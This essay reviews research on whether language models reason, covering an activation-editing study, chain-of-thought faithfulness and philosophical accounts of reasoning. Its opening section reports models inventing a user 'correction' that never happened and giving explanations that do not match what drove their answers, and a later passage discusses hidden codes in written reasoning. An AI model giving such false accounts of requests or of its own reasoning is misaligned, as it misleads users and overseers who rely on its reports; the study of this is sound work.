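Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, altered models' internal activity and observed how their reasoning accounted for the change. For example, Ou asked for a haiku about a cellphone and, without changing the prompt, planted the topic "quark" in the model's internal activity as it read the request. The study used six open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and eight pairs of topics.

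When models were asked to quote the request they had been given, they named the planted topic in 47 of the 48 combinations of model and topic. Ou could clearly score the poems of four models, which wrote about the planted topic in 95 of 96 attempts. Adding a warning to the prompt hardly helped, even when the warning named the true topic. At most 4% of the warned attempts produced a poem about the true topic alone, though some models put both topics into one poem.

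The warnings did change the reasoning. One model was given a request about a quark and a planted topic of antibiotics. After a warning that named the quark, it wrote that the user had first asked for a quark and then "corrected themselves", though the user had made no correction. In the model that Ou examined most closely, such invented stories about the user appeared in 8% of responses to a vague warning and 46% of responses to a warning that named the true topic. In the rest, the model continued with the planted topic.

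Ou compares this to choice blindness, in which people given something they didn't choose explain why they chose it. The comparison fits the stories about the user better than the poems. A model that reasons about quarks and then writes about quarks may be describing its process faithfully, since its mistake is about what the user asked. Ou acknowledges that one could describe the edit as changing what the model perceives instead of what it believes. There is some evidence against that reading, because the same warning did correct the model when the false topic was in the prompt as ordinary text.

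The study shows that a model can reason coherently while working on a different task from the one it received. It doesn't measure how often unaltered models misreport their requests, and an outsider who can only type a prompt couldn't make the edit. The results also give reason to interpret internal evidence carefully. The altered models' attention to the true topic was two to three times the usual level, which could look like a sign of careful work, but they still wrote about the planted topic when Ou blocked that attention.

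### What the text does for the model and what a reader sees in it

Despite such results, researchers often treat a model's written reasoning as an explanation. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that about a quarter of the chain-of-thought papers it surveyed explicitly used the written reasoning to interpret models. The paper recommends checking the reasoning with causal tests before treating it as an explanation.

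In *State over Tokens*, Levy and colleagues argue that a model's written reasoning should be read as a state rather than a record of past computation. A state is the information that the next round of computation needs to continue. It has to be useful to the program that reads it, but it doesn't have to describe everything that happened. For example, a program that lists the Catalan numbers could compute two in each round and write down only the second, giving 1, 5, 42. It could continue from this list even though half of the results are missing. The text can also mean something different to the model than to a reader, as in their version of the program that adds ten to every number.

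A model can therefore need its written reasoning to reach an answer even if that reasoning doesn't explain the answer. Some evidence suggests that models mostly don't use such private codes. When Lanham and colleagues had another model reword the reasoning, which would have scrambled any code that depended on word choice, accuracy stayed about the same. The model that read "20%" in the Huhulian problem also calculated 20% of 30%, just as a person would. Neither result rules out subtler codes, or codes in newer models.

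Even if the words mean what they seem to, readers may misjudge which sentences influenced later ones. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) took reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 on easy arithmetic problems and deleted one earlier sentence at a time. If the model then wrote a different next sentence, the deleted one had influenced it. They gave 50 questions about these texts to 80 people with university degrees, who had to pick which of four earlier sentences had influenced a marked one.

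The participants were right 29% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and nobody reached 50%. Neither experience with AI nor taking longer made a significant difference. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed, the popular choice was right ten times. Random guessing would do at least that well about 7% of the time.

One problem concerned James, who runs 60-metre sprints. The marked sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice of earlier sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model began its next sentence with a plan instead of the distance. Most readers would probably choose an earlier sentence that gave the same distance, but deleting that one made no difference, presumably because the model could still read the distance in the question.

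By this measure, a sentence counts as influential if it changes what the model writes next, even if the calculation and the final answer stay the same. A fact that appears twice may count as having no influence, since deleting either copy leaves the other. The participants therefore failed at a narrower task than understanding how the model solved the problem, but it is the same task anyone attempts when they claim to see from the text why a model wrote a particular sentence.

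## What it would mean for a model to reason

A model's unfaithful account of how it reached an answer doesn't settle whether it reasoned. People often give wrong accounts of how they reached a conclusion, and we don't conclude from this that they never reason. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that whether a model reasons depends on whether reasoning means thinking as humans do or carrying out a certain function. Writers use the word in at least three ways, and each calls for different evidence.

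### Three meanings of the word

On a behavioural view, a system reasons if its answers track the relevant facts across new and altered cases. In *Language and Thought*, Rothschild (2025) sets a standard of this kind by asking whether a system regularly draws reasonably good inferences about many of the subjects people reason about, such as causes, numbers and other people's aims, and does so by more than memorising. He thinks large language models clearly pass. In 2024, for example, he asked a GPT-4 model what would happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch too short. It answered that the table would tilt and gravity would pull the roll towards the lower side.

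Rothschild's best argument against the idea that models merely copy is that there isn't enough text in the world for a model to have seen most of its prompts together with their answers. Even a model that replied by reproducing a passage from its training data would have to pick the right passage for a new question, which is itself a hard inference. His view also has precedents in Descartes, who thought in 1637 that no machine could arrange words to give a sensible answer to whatever anyone said to it, and Turing, who proposed in 1950 to ask whether machines could converse like people instead of whether they could think.

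The phrase "more than memorising" already implies something about process, though. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length. It would talk as well as a person, but only by looking up replies. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022) quotes a passage concluding that someone can accept a psychological test as valid for people and still doubt what it means when a language model passes.

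Block's machine is the main reason to hold a process view, on which a system reasons only if its internal steps implement an inference. Højer (2025) takes this view in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, where he defines reasoning as roughly the process of thinking logically and systematically to reach a conclusion. He argues that researchers began to call models reasoners because the format of their output looks like step-by-step working, not because anyone had found a logical process behind it. The difference matters in practice because a procedure that applies a rule correctly will handle every case the rule covers, while a regularity learned from examples may fail on any of them.

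A stricter view requires the system to grasp its reasons, or to be answerable to them. Chacón Sartori explains this using the basing relation, the link between a belief and the grounds on which someone holds it. A student who ignores the teacher's sound explanation but still gives the right answer doesn't know it, because the answer doesn't rest on the explanation. In one of his compiler experiments, the model recommended a change that was supposed to reduce cache misses, which occur when a processor fails to find data in its fast memory. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the rate of misses hardly changed.

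This shows that the action didn't rest on the stated reason, but it may have rested on another one. Chacón Sartori describes a craftsman who knows from long experience where to strike the chisel but can't say why. He calls language models the inverse of this craftsman because they always have an explanation. But a model that acts well and explains badly could also have the craftsman's kind of skill and simply add a bad explanation, and his separate scores for actions and explanations can't distinguish these possibilities.

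Other versions of the stricter view add further requirements. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes critics who tie human reasoning to having a body and taking part in shared practices with norms. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) discusses an argument by Stoljar and Zhang, who hold that an inference is correct only if the beliefs it starts from confirm or entail the conclusion. They say a model's starting beliefs would only ever be about patterns of words, which don't support conclusions about the world. That seems too hasty, because facts about words can also be evidence about the world. If thousands of texts name Paris as the capital of France, that is fairly good evidence that it is.

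### Højer's argument from Markov kernels

Højer supports his process view with some mathematics. A Markov kernel is a fixed rule that assigns to each input a set of probabilities for the possible outputs. For a language model, the input *x* is the text so far, up to a maximum length, and the output *y* is the next token:

κ(*y* | *x*) = the probability that *y* comes next after *x*

The rule is "Markov" because it depends only on the current text, not on how that text came about. Training adjusts the kernel to fit a large body of text, and Højer points out that nothing in training enforces the laws of logic. When a model seems to follow a logical rule, its kernel has merely fit a regularity in the data, which may not hold in the next case. He concludes that language models are statistical pattern matchers, not genuine reasoners, and would call what they do "inference" in the statistician's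 sense.

The mathematical description is correct for a model with fixed weights and a limited context, but it also fits a program that reads "if P then Q" and "P" and prints "Q". That program's kernel gives "Q" a probability of 1. The description fits any bounded computer that chooses its output from its input and current state, including a pocket calculator or a theorem prover with limited memory. If having a kernel ruled out reasoning, then programs with the explicit logical mechanisms that Højer finds missing couldn't reason either. People might not be able to reason either, if what a brain does next depends only on its present state and surroundings.

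A kernel specifies which outputs follow which inputs, and how often, but not how the system produces them, which is what matters on a process view. For example, a program that adds by carrying digits and a table of stored sums have the same kernel for every sum in the table. Højer comes close to acknowledging this omission when he writes that a language model's kernel is only implicit, which obscures its structure.

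A language model can't look up its next-token probabilities in a table with an entry for every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of 1,000, there are 50,000<sup>1000</sup> possible full-length inputs, or about 10<sup>4699</sup>. No model could store that many entries, so its weights must produce the probabilities by a far more compact procedure. That procedure may not be logical, but calling it pattern matching doesn't rule out logic, because the rule for carrying digits in addition is also a pattern.

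Højer is more convincing when he says that training doesn't guarantee logical consistency, and the tests with altered problems found many violations. But training can produce a mechanism without guaranteeing it. Rewarding correct sums, for example, may produce something that adds, even if the designers never asked for an adder. People aren't guaranteed to be consistent either. They commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues point out in *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) that psychologists don't conclude from this that people can't reason about such probabilities. The lack of a guarantee is a good reason to check a model's logic, but it doesn't show that the model has none.

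Højer's paper may be most useful for the two measures it proposes. The first, δ, is one minus the probability a model gives to a conclusion that follows from the premises. The second, ε, is how far the model's probabilities shift when someone rewrites the input without changing its logic. Suppose a model reads "If it rains, the street gets wet. It is raining. So the street is" and gives "wet" a probability of 97%. Then δ is 0.03. If swapping the first two sentences lowers "wet" to 92% and no other word loses probability, the shift is 0.05.

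Both measures are too strict for longer answers. A model that begins its conclusion with "Therefore" gives the expected word a low probability at that point, but it has made no logical mistake. A reworded question may also reasonably lead to a reworded answer. Comparing the meanings of complete answers, as semantic entropy does, would avoid these problems. Højer accepts that the measures could only show how stable a kernel is, so even a perfect score wouldn't convince him that a model reasons.

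### The appearance of inference to the best explanation

Much everyday reasoning isn't deductive. If a laptop is missing and there are footprints by the window, a burglary explains both facts better than a friend borrowing the laptop and leaving through the window. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, argue that language models only appear to reason this way.

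They argue that a model reproduces the form of such explanations from examples it has seen. Asked why a car won't start on a cold morning, it may mention a weak battery and thick engine oil, then settle on the battery, because people often finish explanations of car trouble by naming the most likely cause. On their account, the model does this without understanding cars, having any experience of them or checking whether the battery is flat. When the true cause is unusual, it may give the familiar one with the same confidence.

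The best answer draws on a concession in the paper about Bayesian networks, which are programs that calculate how probable each possible cause is, given the evidence. Floridi and colleagues say that when such a network finds the most probable explanation of a patient's symptoms, it is effectively performing inference to the best explanation. The network does this without understanding illness, having a body or examining anyone, so those deficits can't be what disqualifies a language model. Floridi and colleagues also place forming explanatory hypotheses before testing them, so a failure to test an explanation doesn't show that it was produced without inference.

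The network qualifies because it weighs each hypothesis *h* against the evidence *e*:

P(*h* | *e*) ∝ P(*e* | *h*) × P(*h*)

Here P(*h*) is how probable the hypothesis was beforehand, and P(*e* | *h*) is how probable it makes the evidence. Suppose a flat battery accounts for 70% of such breakdowns and an empty tank for the other 30%. The driver then adds that the engine turns over briskly, which would happen in perhaps 5% of cases with a flat battery and 90% with an empty tank. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.035 for the battery and 0.27 for the tank, so the probability of a flat battery falls from 70% to about 11%.

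A model that only repeats the usual explanation will still blame the battery, while one that weighs the evidence will switch to another explanation and switch back when the detail changes. Researchers can test whether a model does this over many unfamiliar cases, much as paired scoring tests whether a model responds to a hidden constraint. Success wouldn't prove that the model calculates as a Bayesian network does, and some philosophers think inference to the best explanation differs from this calculation. But success would make it hard to claim that the model has "only the appearance" of reasoning without saying what the network has, beyond correct responses to evidence, that the model lacks.

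### Competence and performance

A model's failures need to be interpreted as carefully as its successes. Linguists distinguish competence, what a system knows or can do in principle, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. An English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim", but if the same person can't follow a sentence in Mandarin, they lack the knowledge to understand it.

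Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers who compare people with machines should borrow psychology's distinction between what a subject knows (competence) and what it does (performance). Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, so they know more than their clumsiness suggests. A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees don't have the vocal tract for English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

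Firestone draws three rules from studies of image recognition.

| Rule | Apparent difference | Result of a fairer comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Give machines human limits | Tiny changes to a picture fool machines but not people | When the machines saw pictures through a model of the retina, the changes needed to make them see a cat as a dog also made it look doglike to people |
| Give people machine limits | Machines label meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle" | People who had to choose from the machine's labels agreed with it more often than chance |
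| Fit the task to each | As a picture shrinks to a small patch, people suddenly stop recognising it, while machines get worse gradually | On patches chosen to suit machines, they showed the same sudden drop |

One failure remained after Firestone's checks. Nine image-recognition networks did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network learned nothing useful from a million. Firestone took this as a real gap in those networks, though he allowed that another test might reveal the ability. The cause of such gaps is less certain. Some researchers had thought networks needed feedback connections for this kind of visual reasoning, but Funke, Borowski and colleagues found that these might not be necessary in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (2021).

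A language model can fail a question for reasons other than lacking the ability being tested. It receives "strawberry" in chunks rather than letter by letter, for example, and a tester may forbid it to write out any working. Grzankowski and colleagues therefore treat a failure as evidence against an ability only to the extent that lacking the ability is the best explanation. They give the example of a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but scores at chance on everyone else's. The tutor would reasonably suspect that the student had cheated or memorised the questions, but would have no reason to suspect this after one bad result on a noisy afternoon.

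Defenders of models can abuse this distinction by blaming every failure on a bad prompt, tokenization, or a limit on the answer's length. Each excuse may be true, but it implies a prediction. If tokenization caused a model to miscount letters, the model should do better when the word's letters are separated. If it doesn't, the defender should give up that excuse. A defender who always switches to another excuse is claiming a competence that no result could disprove.

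Sceptics make the opposite mistake when they treat every failure as proof that the ability is missing. Floridi and colleagues come close to this. They suggest that GPT-4's high scores on reasoning tests may come from patterns in its training data, count failures on slightly altered puzzles as a sign that models lack understanding, and describe better explanations from newer models as a more convincing imitation. Any of these judgements could be right in a particular case, but if sceptics always applied them, no result would count as evidence that a model can reason.

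This policy often goes with a flattering picture of people. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner uses "anthropofabulation" to mean judging other minds against an inflated idea of human competence. People who study a list containing "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream" often confidently remember that it also contained "sleep". Grzankowski and colleagues see a parallel between this error and some hallucinations in language models. In both cases, the mistake suggests that the person or model is relying on association, but it doesn't show that they can do nothing else.

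### A model that is always right and explains itself wrongly

Suppose a model answers the car wash question correctly in every version researchers try. Whatever the distance or wording, it recommends driving when the car has to be at the car wash and walking when the errand is to buy a gift card. When asked why it recommends driving, it gives saving time as the reason. The researchers then add a traffic jam that makes driving slower than walking. The model still recommends driving whenever the car has to be there, so saving time did not determine its answers.

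| View | Does the model reason about the errand? | Finding that would count for it | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Yes | More correct answers on errands unlike those tested | Repeated failures on new errands that no feature of the test explains, or the tested versions turning up in its training data |
| Process | Not yet known | An internal state that represents the need for the car and changes the answer when researchers alter it | Separate stored answers for car washes, tyre shops and so on, with no shared step |
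| Stricter, based on reasons | Not on the evidence of its explanation | The need for the car guiding its choice, its explanation and its response to objections | Explanations that go on changing without any connection to its choices |

On the behavioural view, the model's false explanation is a failure at a different task, describing itself. Someone who holds this view could say that the model reasons well about errands but badly about its own answers, as Nisbett and Wilson thought people often do.

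On a process view, the model's explanation is only one possible source of evidence, and it has turned out to be a bad one. The correct answers still matter because they make a crude rule such as "short distance, so walk" very unlikely, but researchers can't tell from them whether the model uses one general step or a large collection of special cases. To find out, they would have to intervene inside the model and check that they had changed how it handles the errand, not just the first word of its reply.

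Holders of the stricter view would disagree with one another. Chacón Sartori would deny that the model understands, because the reason it gives isn't what produces its choice. Someone more persuaded by the example of the craftsman could accept that the model acts for a reason it fails to report, provided that the need for the car does produce the choice. More answers about car washes wouldn't satisfy those who require a body or a place in human practices. They might change their minds about a system that had to act in the world and answer to other people for its claims, but they would need to say in advance what it would have to do, so that researchers had something to test.
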